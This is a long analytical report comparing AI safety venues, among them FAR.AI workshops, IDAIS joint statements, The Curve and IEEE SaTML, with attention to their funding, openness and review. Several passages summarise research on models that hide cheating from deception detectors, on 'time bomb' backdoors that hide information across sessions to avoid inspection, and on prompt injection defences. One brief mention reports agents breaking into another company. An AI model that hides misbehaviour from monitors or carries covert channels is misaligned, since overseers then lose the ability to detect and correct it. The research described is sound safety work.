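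In Singapore, Mark Brakel spoke about the tactics that large AI companies use to resist regulation. The committees have also chosen critics of safety research as speakers. In London, Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the UK institute, compared research on scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Several other speakers there worked on scheming.

The companies have more influence over the evidence than over the choice of speakers. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI described how an AI model reviews all the code changes that the company's developers propose, and reported that over 80% of the developers' reactions were positive, a figure only OpenAI could check. Sam Bowman presented Anthropic's first report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work, a 60-page document based on information the company gathered from hundreds of people. Researchers elsewhere can't do such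 work themselves, so they benefit from hearing about it but are poorly placed to notice what a company has left out.

FAR.AI probably shapes the programme more than any company does. Gleave sat on four of the five named committees and opened the meetings in San Diego and London. In London he argued that safety lacked a shared engineering standard, and in Seoul he made a similar case on the opening panel. In its summary of the Seoul meeting, FAR.AI presented the whole day as evidence that the field needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards. Many of the talks fit that description, but a different host might have found another theme in them.

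### What becomes public, and who checks it

FAR.AI publishes recordings of many talks and a written summary of each recent workshop. The San Francisco organisers took seven months to release their recordings, while FAR.AI's summary of San Diego appeared about two weeks after the event. Its list of San Diego sessions includes the opening, the keynote and all 30 main and lightning talks. It leaves out the conversation with Buchanan, the funders' panel and the closing session with company staff, three sessions that outsiders may have most wanted to hear.

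FAR.AI's rules for the *London Alignment Workshop* put all interactions at the venue and on the event's online platforms off the record by default. A participant could agree to let someone report a conversation, and speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record, in which case the organisers told the audience. Journalists could attend and move around freely if they wore badges, but they needed the consent of everyone present to record or photograph a private session. FAR.AI could remove people who broke the rules or restrict them from future events. It applied the same policy to the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. FAR.AI does not give reasons for the rules in the policy. Company researchers may speak more freely under them, but outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

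The workshops don't provide reviewers for the talks or written reports for later readers. The audience can object, as participants did in San Francisco, but a short talk leaves little time to examine the evidence. In Singapore, FAR.AI fitted more than 40 presentations into one day, including 20 five-minute lightning talks. A listener can learn in five minutes that a result exists and decide whether to read more about it, but checking the result takes longer.

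This matters less when another venue has already reviewed the work. In London, Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind presented the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of what happens when developers penalise a model for deception detected from its internal activity. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented it again in Seoul and reported that a heavier penalty mostly taught the model to hide its cheating, either by making excuses for it or by changing the activity that the detector reads. At some settings, though, the penalty did make the model work honestly. ICML reviewed the paper and gave it an honourable mention among its outstanding papers, and FAR.AI's workshops brought it to two audiences with a particular interest in it.

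Talks about unpublished results or internal company data don't have this protection. People who weren't there may also rely on FAR.AI's summaries, which mostly list each speaker's claims and leave out whether anyone disputed them. But a separate FAR.AI workshop in Berkeley in April 2024 brought together scientists working on quantitative safety guarantees, and they wrote a position paper that others could cite and criticise.

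### Who pays

The largest known funder of the workshops is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It recommended $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant, though the event may have had other funding. In April 2024 it recommended $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. A year later it recommended another $6.65 million over two years, according to *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's recommended grants. The two larger sums also cover staff and other programmes, so they do not show what a single workshop costs.

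Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists a further $2.16 million over three years for FAR.AI's general work. FAR.AI reports more than $30 million in funding commitments from all sources in 2025, for research as well as events. Besides Coefficient Giving, the main supporters it names are Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund.

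FAR.AI also does paid consulting for companies that build advanced AI. In *We are committed to transparency*, it limits income from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its yearly revenue. It does not mention the AI Safety Fund there, so it is unclear whether the fund's grants count towards the limit. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and often cannot discuss its tests of unreleased models, but it refuses contracts that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models.

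These rules are the closest FAR.AI has come to publicly addressing company influence. They limit how much it depends on the companies for money, but they do not cover the choice of committee members or speakers. FAR.AI also depends on Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the research presented at the workshops. A researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving's priorities are wrong might hesitate to explain why in a room full of its grantees, even off the record.

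### Whether participants change their views or their work

FAR.AI wants machine learning researchers to understand the risks better and to stay involved in safety research. It does not appear to have published a survey showing whether they do. Tan reports positive feedback from New Orleans and credits the workshop with bringing alignment into the mainstream, but gives no figures for either claim. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose steeply during these years, but so did public concern about AI after the release of ChatGPT, and the workshops reached only a few hundred people a year.

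In testimonials on FAR.AI's website, Knox calls the workshop the most productive academic event "per unit of time" that he has attended, Dragan describes it as becoming her "go-to event in alignment", and Bengio praises FAR.AI's work in general. Knox and Dragan were committee members for the series and Bengio was a keynote speaker, so their opinions are weak evidence of what a typical participant thought.

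Lim's account is more informative because it describes specific changes: a clearer research question, criticism from an expert and a possible collaborator. But Lim wrote it within weeks of the meeting and had already decided to move into AI safety. To learn whether the workshops persuade people who have not made that decision, FAR.AI would have to ask sceptical participants about their views and research plans before they arrived and again a year later.

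## Other closed meetings: joint statements and off-the-record debate

FAR.AI's workshops produce talks and conversations but no joint statement. The Singapore government and the International Dialogues on AI Safety invite people to meet and write joint statements, and they publish the participants' names. The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley, hosts off-the-record debate. In 2026 it ran largely under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal the speaker's identity or affiliation.

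### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, three days after FAR.AI's workshop in Singapore, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for safety research. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped write the resulting text, told Euronews (2025) that a recent AI summit in Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that the Singapore government was clever to say that people did agree.

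The guests included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, officials from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The campaign group ControlAI also sent a representative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists all the participants, but its account of the process does not explain how the organisers chose them.

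A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and on about a dozen other research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All the participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several revisions. The aim was to keep points of "broad consensus". The account mentions no vote or way of recording dissent. It calls the participants contributors, not signatories, and adds that they were expressing their own views and not necessarily their employers'. A name on the list therefore shows that someone took part, but not necessarily that they endorsed every line.

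The text divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes benchmarks, forecasts, and secure facilities where outside auditors can test a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result.
- **Control** covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when necessary. In 2025 it also included research on helping society to withstand failures.

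Rival companies and countries could agree on this partly because the text leaves out policy research. Song and colleagues also emphasise "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing results. They compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, and give agreed risk thresholds as an example from AI.

Singapore's AI safety institute described the Consensus as a living document when it published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) on its website, and a second meeting revised it on 18–19 May 2026. The participants came from 13 countries, and the steering committee had 14 members, including one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth research area because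 a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The last point is close to a policy demand, although the document still excluded policy research.

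### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Dialogues address governments directly. Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first one shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023, with FAR.AI as a partner. The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The table draws on that page, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and the AIR account reprints the London statement in English and Chinese.

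| Meeting | Date | Signatories or participants | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | 19 signatories | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, and a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | About 25 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton | A ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
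| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | About 33 signatories, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | International emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verifying it |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Participants included Hinton, Yao and Russell | Mandatory safety testing, red lines that other countries can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
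| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Signatories included all four founders | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The statements build on each other. At Ditchley Park the signatories proposed "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system crossing them, and in Beijing they specified the lines. The Venice meeting focused on enforcement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed there, would require developers to show their own governments that a system will not cross lines like those from Beijing. Countries could refuse market access to developers who broke global standards.

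In London the signatories shifted their focus from AI systems acting on their own to criminals and terrorists misusing them. They predicted that non-state groups "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model must be tested and its release might have to be delayed, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary commitments.

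Fewer people from Western AI companies signed these demands. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, but FAR.AI's list for the first three statements identifies only one employee of a leading Western developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice. The contents may explain the difference from Singapore. It is harder for an OpenAI researcher to sign a call for regulators to shut models down than to support more work on audits, which would not embarrass the company.

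### How a joint statement differs from peer review

These meetings have no peer reviewer to check whether the evidence supports a claim and recommend rejecting the paper if it doesn't. Participants discuss a text until enough of them will accept it, which removes whatever they would refuse to sign. This can eliminate wild claims, but it can also eliminate true ones that are awkward for somebody, or replace them with vague wording. For example, two people can both support a ban on AI systems that "seek power" while disagreeing about which systems do.

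The lack of review matters more for some claims than for others. The signatures are better evidence than any review could be that prominent Chinese and Western scientists will publicly support the same red lines. But the London forecast about cyberattacks will turn out true or false regardless of who signed it. The signatures show that well-informed people were worried, but the statement gives neither references nor a probability, and a reviewer would probably have asked for both.

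A long list of names can also make support look more independent than it is. The signatories talked to each other and worked on the same text, and four of the 33 in Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the meeting. Six of the eight people on Singapore's 2025 planning committee had already signed a statement from the Dialogues, and all four founders of the Dialogues then joined the 2026 committee. The London statement and the new Consensus, written about a month apart, both warn of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks, but they don't count as two separate findings.

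Joint statements are more open than anonymous peer review in that readers can see who supports the text and where most of them work. But they don't show who stayed away or what the participants argued about, and none of the organisers' accounts of the five Dialogues mentions anyone who declined to sign.

Wide consultation doesn't guarantee careful checking either. A diagram caption in the 2025 Consensus uses a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons to illustrate the overlap between development and control. By the document's own definitions, a filter outside the system belongs to control and one built into it belongs to development. The caption instead assigns the external filter to development and the built-in one to risk assessment. This error reached the published version even though more than 100 people had a chance to comment. Peer-reviewed papers contain plenty of similar errors,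 but their reviewers are specifically asked to look for them.

The advantage of a joint statement is that it can be written quickly. Tsinghua IIIS reports that the participants in London drafted and signed theirs in three days. AAAI takes far longer to review a paper, and a warning about the next twelve months would lose much of its value during the review.

There is little evidence that these texts have changed policy. The clearest outside citation is in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Its footnotes refer to the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, but this does not show that any government acted on them. The scientists also presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. According to FAR.AI's page, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but the page mentions no law or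 decision that followed.

### The Curve and the Chatham House Rule

The Curve, a conference now run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, began in 2024 with 220 people, according to the institute's *The Curve 2025* (2025). In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, the activist and author Eli Pariser counted about 350 people at the second edition. A few hundred came to the third on 2–4 October 2026. People can apply, but they need an invitation to attend. The organisers deliberately mix safety advocates with people who want faster AI development, and company executives with trade union leaders and members of Congress. Standard tickets cost between $450 and $2,000, with discounts for people who can't afford them.

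Accounts differ on how much of the 2026 meeting the Chatham House Rule covered. Before the event, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* announced a separate track under the rule and recordings of some other sessions. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, reports that the rule applied to "much of" the conference. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), on his blog *thezvi*, writes that the rule was the default for the whole conference because AI had become serious business in both Washington and San Francisco. The accounts are compatible if speakers could opt out of the default, and Pariser quotes some by name, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board.

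The institute wanted the rule to let speakers "go beyond their public positions", and some seem to have done so. Pariser heard the leader of an AI laboratory say that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, had substantially increased his fear of losing control. A friend at a major laboratory told Pariser that his company's alignment plan was basically the same as a rival's, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for more than 14 months ahead.

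It is harder to tell how much of this candour came from the rule. Support for slowing down was already public. Pariser mentions a letter in which more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top laboratories asked the US government to back international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The rule also does not free participants to share trade secrets. Mowshowitz skipped the forecasting sessions partly because people with inside knowledge would not be able to share it. He found some technical discussions good and others full of tired talking points, which he blamed partly on inviting more senior people, who knew less about the current state of AI.

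The rule against identifying speakers mainly disadvantages outsiders. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that several speakers wanted to limit how intelligent AI systems may become, and considered their apparent agreement newsworthy. *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), a summary of that report, says the rule prevented Platformer from naming them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the speakers run AI companies or campaign against them, which greatly affects what the agreement means. The speakers also gave few details of how a limit would work, and nobody outside the room knows whom to ask. After an earlier edition of the event, by contrast, *Reflections on The Curve*, in the organisers' newsletter Second Thoughts, published signed reactions, including one by Joe Allen, an editor at the populist outlet War Room, who called the event "an incubator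 for ideological mutants".

The rule allows people to report a group's views if they leave out the names. The Curve's organisers put up posters where participants could mark their opinions with pins. Mowshowitz reports that in 2026 a majority expected an AI system to train a better successor on its own within two years. On another poster, participants rated the importance of AI slightly lower than the year before. He had an AI model count the pins on that poster and later corrected the result because the model had probably included unused pins.

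## The case for a specialist conference with proceedings: IEEE SaTML

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, has met every year since 2023. It publishes peer-reviewed papers that anyone can cite, whereas participants in The Curve may repeat only part of what they heard there. Like NeurIPS, SaTML has an open call, double-blind review and archival proceedings. But it is much smaller, it takes papers on a narrower range of subjects, and many of its rules resemble those of computer security conferences.

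### The founders and their aim

Patrick McDaniel, a computer security researcher, and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto chaired the first programme committee. In the first call, Papernot announced that the conference would study the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems in theory and practice, explore the robustness of learning algorithms, and help to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" for building trustworthy systems. UW ECE (2022), the University of Washington's department of electrical and computer engineering, circulated the call that August. Later organisers reused the phrase almost unchanged in *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the 2025 meeting, which it hosted.

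In the call, the founders neither explained why researchers needed another conference nor criticised the existing ones. Papernot came closest to giving a rationale two years later, when he said that the community "we started putting together at workshops and machine learning and security conferences" now had "its own home" (quoted in Wyllie, 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*). By this account, the researchers already had a community but met at two other fields' conferences. Papernot did not claim that reviewers there had treated their papers badly, a complaint that forms a large part of the Alignment Journal planners' case.

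Wyllie, a student whom Papernot advises, gives a friendly account of the second meeting, in Toronto, but it shows how wide a community the organisers had in mind. Somesh Jha, a security researcher, gave a keynote on watermarks, which are signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. He described several ways of removing them and suggested using them instead to keep AI-generated material out of training data. He also worried that someone could write a damaging article about themselves, forge an AI company's watermark on it and sue the company.

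Deborah Raji, who studies audits of AI systems, gave the next day's keynote. She argued that an audit should make somebody accountable as well as measure performance, and that AI failures do the most harm to people whom the data misrepresents or leaves out. Silva found that safety papers almost never discuss race, but SaTML gave a speaker on unequal harm the same standing on its programme as a speaker on attacks.

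### What SaTML takes from computer security

The organisers have not named the conferences they used as models, but SaTML's review process resembles that of security conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2017), a leading security conference, obtained two reviews for each of 419 papers and then rejected the weakest. Further reviewers and outside experts examined the difficult cases, and the committee discussed 94 papers at a day-and-a-half meeting. It accepted 60. SaTML also starts with two reviews and an early rejection. AAAI now rejects papers in rounds too, so the practice is no longer limited to security conferences.

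Another custom at security conferences is to let authors revise a paper and return it to the same reviewers. According to *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium accepted 16% of valid submissions (211 of 1,311), but 87.3% of the papers it had sent back for major revision. SaTML also offers major revisions, but no comparable figure is available for it.

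SaTML lets authors tell a company about a weakness in its product while the paper is under review. Security researchers need this permission because the company may have to fix the weakness before the paper appears. The conference also moved its submissions from OpenReview, which NeurIPS uses, to HotCRP, which is common at security conferences.

The most important inheritance is probably the threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows and can do. A paper in the 2026 IEEE SaTML program shows why it matters. Frankart and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg studied neural networks that detect fraud on the Ethereum blockchain. Earlier attacks assumed that a fraudster could change the network's input data at will, but a real fraudster can change it only by making valid transactions and paying for them. Under that restriction, the team's attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against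 one type of network with two or three cheap transactions, while another type resisted 85.2% of attacks.

Yao and Juarez of the University of Edinburgh tested 14 methods that use traces in an AI-generated image to identify the model that made it. Attackers with full access to the detection method often had success rates above 80% at removing the traces. With restricted access, they still succeeded more than half the time. Measuring only the methods' accuracy on untouched images would not have revealed this weakness.

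The organisers have also borrowed from machine learning. They allow preprints and list fairness and interpretability among the topics, and they adapted their 2025 rule on authors' use of language models from NeurIPS. Under that rule, authors may use any tool but remain responsible for everything in the paper.

### From a September deadline to Munich

IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* set out the same stages for 2026 as for 2025. The 2025 call, *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives the detailed rules for each stage.

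Submissions were due on 24 September 2025. Authors had to submit an anonymous paper and refer to their earlier work in the third person. They could not have the same work under review at another archival venue. If another conference had rejected the paper, they had to attach the most recent reviews, unedited except to preserve anonymity, and describe how they had dealt with them. The chairs could reject a paper outright if its authors tried to avoid this requirement, for instance by changing only the title.

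This last requirement saves some of the effort wasted when a rejected paper moves from one conference to the next. Its disadvantage is that SaTML's reviewers see the earlier rejection before they have finished forming their own opinion. A safety paper that failed elsewhere because reviewers missed its point would arrive with their verdict attached, although its authors could at least answer it.

**Early rejection, 29 October.** Two reviewers assess the paper's relevance to the conference, novelty, execution and presentation. If the chairs then see no way for it to be accepted, they reject it and assign no more reviewers. This is meant to reduce the committee's workload, but it also lets authors submit the paper elsewhere six weeks before the final decisions. Authors cannot reply before the rejection, so two mistaken reviewers could end a good paper's chances. The full version of IEEE SaTML's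 first call, *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, doesn't mention early rejections, so this stage seems to be a later addition.

During the discussion and revision period, from 19 November to 3 December, authors and reviewers exchange anonymous messages. Authors mainly correct factual errors and answer questions, and they may report new results that help settle a point. They can also revise the paper, so reviewers can check the changes instead of relying on promises to make them. If a reviewer raises a new objection after 3 December, the authors might still have no chance to reply, as happened with some area chairs at NeurIPS.

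Authors get a decision on 10 December, eleven weeks after the deadline. AAAI takes about three weeks longer. An accepted paper may need small changes, which a "shepherd" from the committee oversees. For a limited number of papers, the chairs ask for a major revision and send a detailed summary of what they expect. The authors explain their changes in a marked appendix, and the same reviewers accept or reject the new version. Authors who don't want to revise can withdraw.

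**Publication and conference, 23–25 March 2026.** Under the 2025 rules, authors submit their final version within a month of acceptance, and IEEE publishes it immediately with open access. IEEE may not always have provided open access in practice. In its contents list for the 2024 proceedings, IEEE (2024) marks only the opening pages and the author index as freely available, and directs readers of the papers to sign in or look at subscriptions. Preprints make this less of a problem. At least one author must present the paper at the conference, with exceptions for visa trouble and similar difficulties. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists the programme chairs in Munich as Rachel Cummings of Columbia University and Konrad Rieck, who leads a group on machine learning and security at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute.

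### Research, systematization and position papers

Authors choose one of three categories. A research paper presents new work, evidence or ideas in up to 12 pages, with unlimited space for references and appendices, so authors can keep a long proof or many experiments in the official version. The 34 papers from 2024 fill about 740 pages, an average of nearly 22 each, compared with about nine in AAAI's first alignment issue.

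A systematization of knowledge paper, or SoK, organises and assesses existing results and has the same page limit. It may clarify a research area or present strong evidence for or against a long-held belief in that area. In Munich, Staab and colleagues presented an SoK on data minimization, the legal principle that organisations should collect only the data they need. They found that researchers in other parts of privacy and security had been working on related problems without noticing the connection, and they developed a common framework for comparing the methods.

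SaTML treats systematization papers as more than a service to beginners. One of them, *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, won its best paper award in 2025, according to Imperial College London. Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The title shows that the paper criticizes an active line of research.

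SaTML has accepted position papers since its first year. They run from 5 to 12 pages and can cover open problems, education or effects on society. In the first call, the founders invited opinions on matters of broad interest, promised not to avoid controversial ones, and asked for facts or principled arguments in support.

A position paper can also contain original evidence. Kuo, Yadav and Smith of Carnegie Mellon interviewed people about federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Data protection laws have made the idea attractive, but few organisations use it. The interviewees worried about the model's performance, incentives and whether they could trust the other participants. The researchers concluded that existing research addresses these problems poorly.

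### Competitions

SaTML also invites proposals for competitions. The organisers of each one supply a precise problem and the data or systems needed to work on it, teams compete for the highest score, and the conference sets aside sessions to discuss the results. IEEE SaTML's *Competitions* lists four for 2026:

- In a contest funded by the European Space Agency, teams looked for manipulated summaries of texts about space, and for hidden triggers in models that forecast spacecraft data.
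- Anti-BAD teams tried to remove backdoors from language models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker. The teams did not have the training data, which is the usual position of someone who downloads a model.
- In a contest run by a centre at Berkeley, teams entered AI agents that attacked or defended systems modelled on known software vulnerabilities.
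- PET-ARENA teams attacked a database that answers questions about groups of people while trying to protect each person's data.

The last two are "capture-the-flag" contests, which security researchers have long used for training. They give outsiders an incentive to try to break something, which Navaie found missing from all ten alignment papers in his pilot study. But competitors attack systems that the organisers have chosen, and a team that publishes a defence at SaTML does not have to enter it in a contest.

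### How large the conference is

SaTML has grown since 2024, but its published figures are too incomplete to show by how much. The places and dates in the table come from dblp's bibliographic record, *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, and IEEE SaTML's *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Wyllie and IEEE both give the number of papers for 2024.

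| Edition | Place | Dates | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Raleigh, North Carolina | 8–10 February | Missing | Missing |
| 2024 | Toronto | 9–11 April | Missing | 34 |
| 2025 | Copenhagen | 9–11 April | Missing | Missing |
| 2026 | Munich | 23–25 March | Missing | Missing (123 at most) |
| 2027 | No call found | Missing | Missing | Missing |

IEEE (2025) lists the 2025 proceedings at 1,026 pages in two volumes, which would be about 47 papers if they were as long as those of the year before. The 2026 organisers announced posters for all accepted submissions, "numbered #1–#123", but these may be submission numbers, in which case the conference accepted fewer than 123 papers.

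Without submission totals, nobody outside the committee can calculate SaTML's acceptance rate for any year. The rate would be a weak measure of quality, but the totals would show whether more researchers are choosing SaTML. It is also unclear why there is no 2027 call. The last two deadlines fell in late September, so authors would normally have submitted by now, but the organisers may have changed the dates.

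### What the papers are about

The next table groups papers by the main problem they address, judged from the titles of all 34 papers from 2024 and the abstracts of the 21 papers presented on the first day in Munich. Each paper counts once. Attacks that expose personal data count as privacy, and all other attacks count under attacks and defences, which also includes general security and proofs of robustness. Interpretability includes "recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision from an algorithm.

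| Subject | 2024, whole conference | 2026, first day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 13 | 12 |
| Privacy | 11 | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **34** | **21** |

Attacks, defences and privacy account for about seven papers in ten in both columns. This agreement is partly luck, because organisers group talks by subject, which makes one day a poor sample of a three-day conference. Wyllie reports that attacks filled most of the final day in 2024. Several papers also fit more than one row. BinaryShield, a Microsoft system that lets separate AI services share warnings about attacks without sharing their users' prompts, counts here as a defence, but it exists because of privacy law.

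Much of the privacy research is mathematical. Five titles from 2024 mention differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. Suppose two datasets differ only in one person's record. An algorithm is differentially private with parameter ε if the probability of any set of results from one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether that person's record was included. Researchers achieve this by adding random noise while trying to lose as little accuracy as possible.

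The one alignment paper from 2024 is *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. People can't easily grade the answers of a system that knows more than they do, but they can check whether its answers contradict each other. Alignment researchers study the same problem when they ask how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

### Two papers close to alignment

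In Munich, the first-day paper closest to alignment was a position paper by Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi of Microsoft. They argue that a language model can hide information in its output and recover it when that text later comes back as input. Developers usually assume that a model remembers nothing after a session ends unless someone stores it, but a user who pastes an earlier answer into a new conversation could unknowingly carry the hidden information over.

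To demonstrate this, they built backdoors they call time bombs. An ordinary backdoor responds to a single trigger, whereas a time bomb activates only after a series of interactions has met its hidden conditions. Someone who inspected each conversation separately might therefore see nothing wrong. The researchers add that models could use the same channel to communicate secretly with other agents, cheat on benchmarks or learn more about their own situation.

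The demonstration shows that people can give a model this ability through prompting or further training. It does not show that models develop it unaided, a possibility the paper calls more speculative. The table therefore counts the paper as an attack. An alignment researcher would probably be more interested in the speculative possibility, because a model that hid information on its own initiative could escape its supervisors without an outside attacker.

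The other paper concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. Wang, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, trained a separate model called DataFilter on simulated attacks. It receives the user's instruction and the outside material, deletes whatever looks like a malicious instruction, and passes the rest to the main model. Users can therefore add it to a commercial model whose workings they can't see. On several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced successful attacks to nearly zero with little loss of usefulness.

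A real attacker would look for the cases that the filter misses. Xiang and colleagues addressed this problem in a paper presented later the same day. Their system, RobustRAG, answers questions from retrieved passages, some of which an attacker may have planted. It divides the passages into groups, produces an answer from each group alone, and combines the answers so that a few bad groups can't control the result. For some questions, though not all, they can prove a minimum quality of answer even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, as long as the number of planted passages stays below a limit. This is the kind of worst-case evidence that Navaie wants from safety researchers.

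### A safety venue, or a security venue that admits safety work?

The subject count mostly supports the view that SaTML is a security and privacy conference. Alignment is not on its list of topics, and at most two of the 55 papers in the two columns are about alignment, even counting the time-bomb paper. Many of the others address real but limited harms, such as an unfair loan decision or a stolen model. The organisers describe the subject as trustworthy machine learning and have not presented SaTML as the main venue for AI safety.

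The case for calling SaTML a safety venue depends on how much security research counts as safety research. Misuse falls within AI safety, and an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions could cause serious harm whatever its own goals are. Five of the 21 first-day papers, or about 24%, deal with attacks on language models or with securing systems built on them. Three of the four competitions also involve language models or agents. Silva found 6.4% for NeurIPS in 2025, using a definition that also covers securing highly capable systems. The two percentages come from different methods, and SaTML's covers only one day, but such a wide gap suggests that SaTML devotes a much larger share of its program to this part of safety than NeurIPS does.

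"Security and privacy venue" better describes SaTML's programme as a whole. Safety researchers who study attackers will find reviewers there who know their literature, though people dispute whether specialists also make better judges. Researchers who study what a system might do without an attacker may have to argue that their work belongs there. The forty-page proof about obedience under observation could appear in full, since appendices have no length limit, but reviewers would first have to be convinced that it was relevant, perhaps by presenting it as work on verification, which is on the list of topics.

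## The case for one association for safety and ethics: IASEAI

SaTML's organisers built a community around research on attacks, privacy and robustness. Like SaTML, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds a yearly conference and publishes peer-reviewed papers. It also recruits members and affiliated organisations and campaigns for binding rules on AI.

IASEAI's name joins two fields that have often been rivals. AI ethics mostly deals with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and environmental damage. AI safety researchers tend to worry more about systems more capable than today's. Some ethics researchers think that talk of human extinction distracts governments from injustices they could correct now. Some safety researchers reply that even serious present harms are small compared with a permanent loss of control over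 AI.

### How the association began and who runs it

CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with IASEAI, traces the association to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments' efforts to cooperate then lost momentum. In May 2024 a steering committee under Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had also helped found the International Dialogues, set out to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". The association became a non-profit in November 2024, three months before its first conference.

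This history explains why the founders wanted a public voice, but not why they put safety and ethics in one organisation. When Russell opened the first conference, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, he told the audience that humanity could have a world with safe and ethical AI or a world with no AI, and that it was pursuing a third option. He treated safety and ethics as a single condition for having AI at all, which is different from arguing that two groups of researchers should share a conference.

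Ethics specialists help to run the association as well as speak at its events. Its Council develops its policies and guides work on community, research, policy and education. The Council's community committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, all known for their work on ethics and the social effects of AI. CDAC's director, Helen McElhinney, also sits on the committee. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford has become an affiliate of the association.

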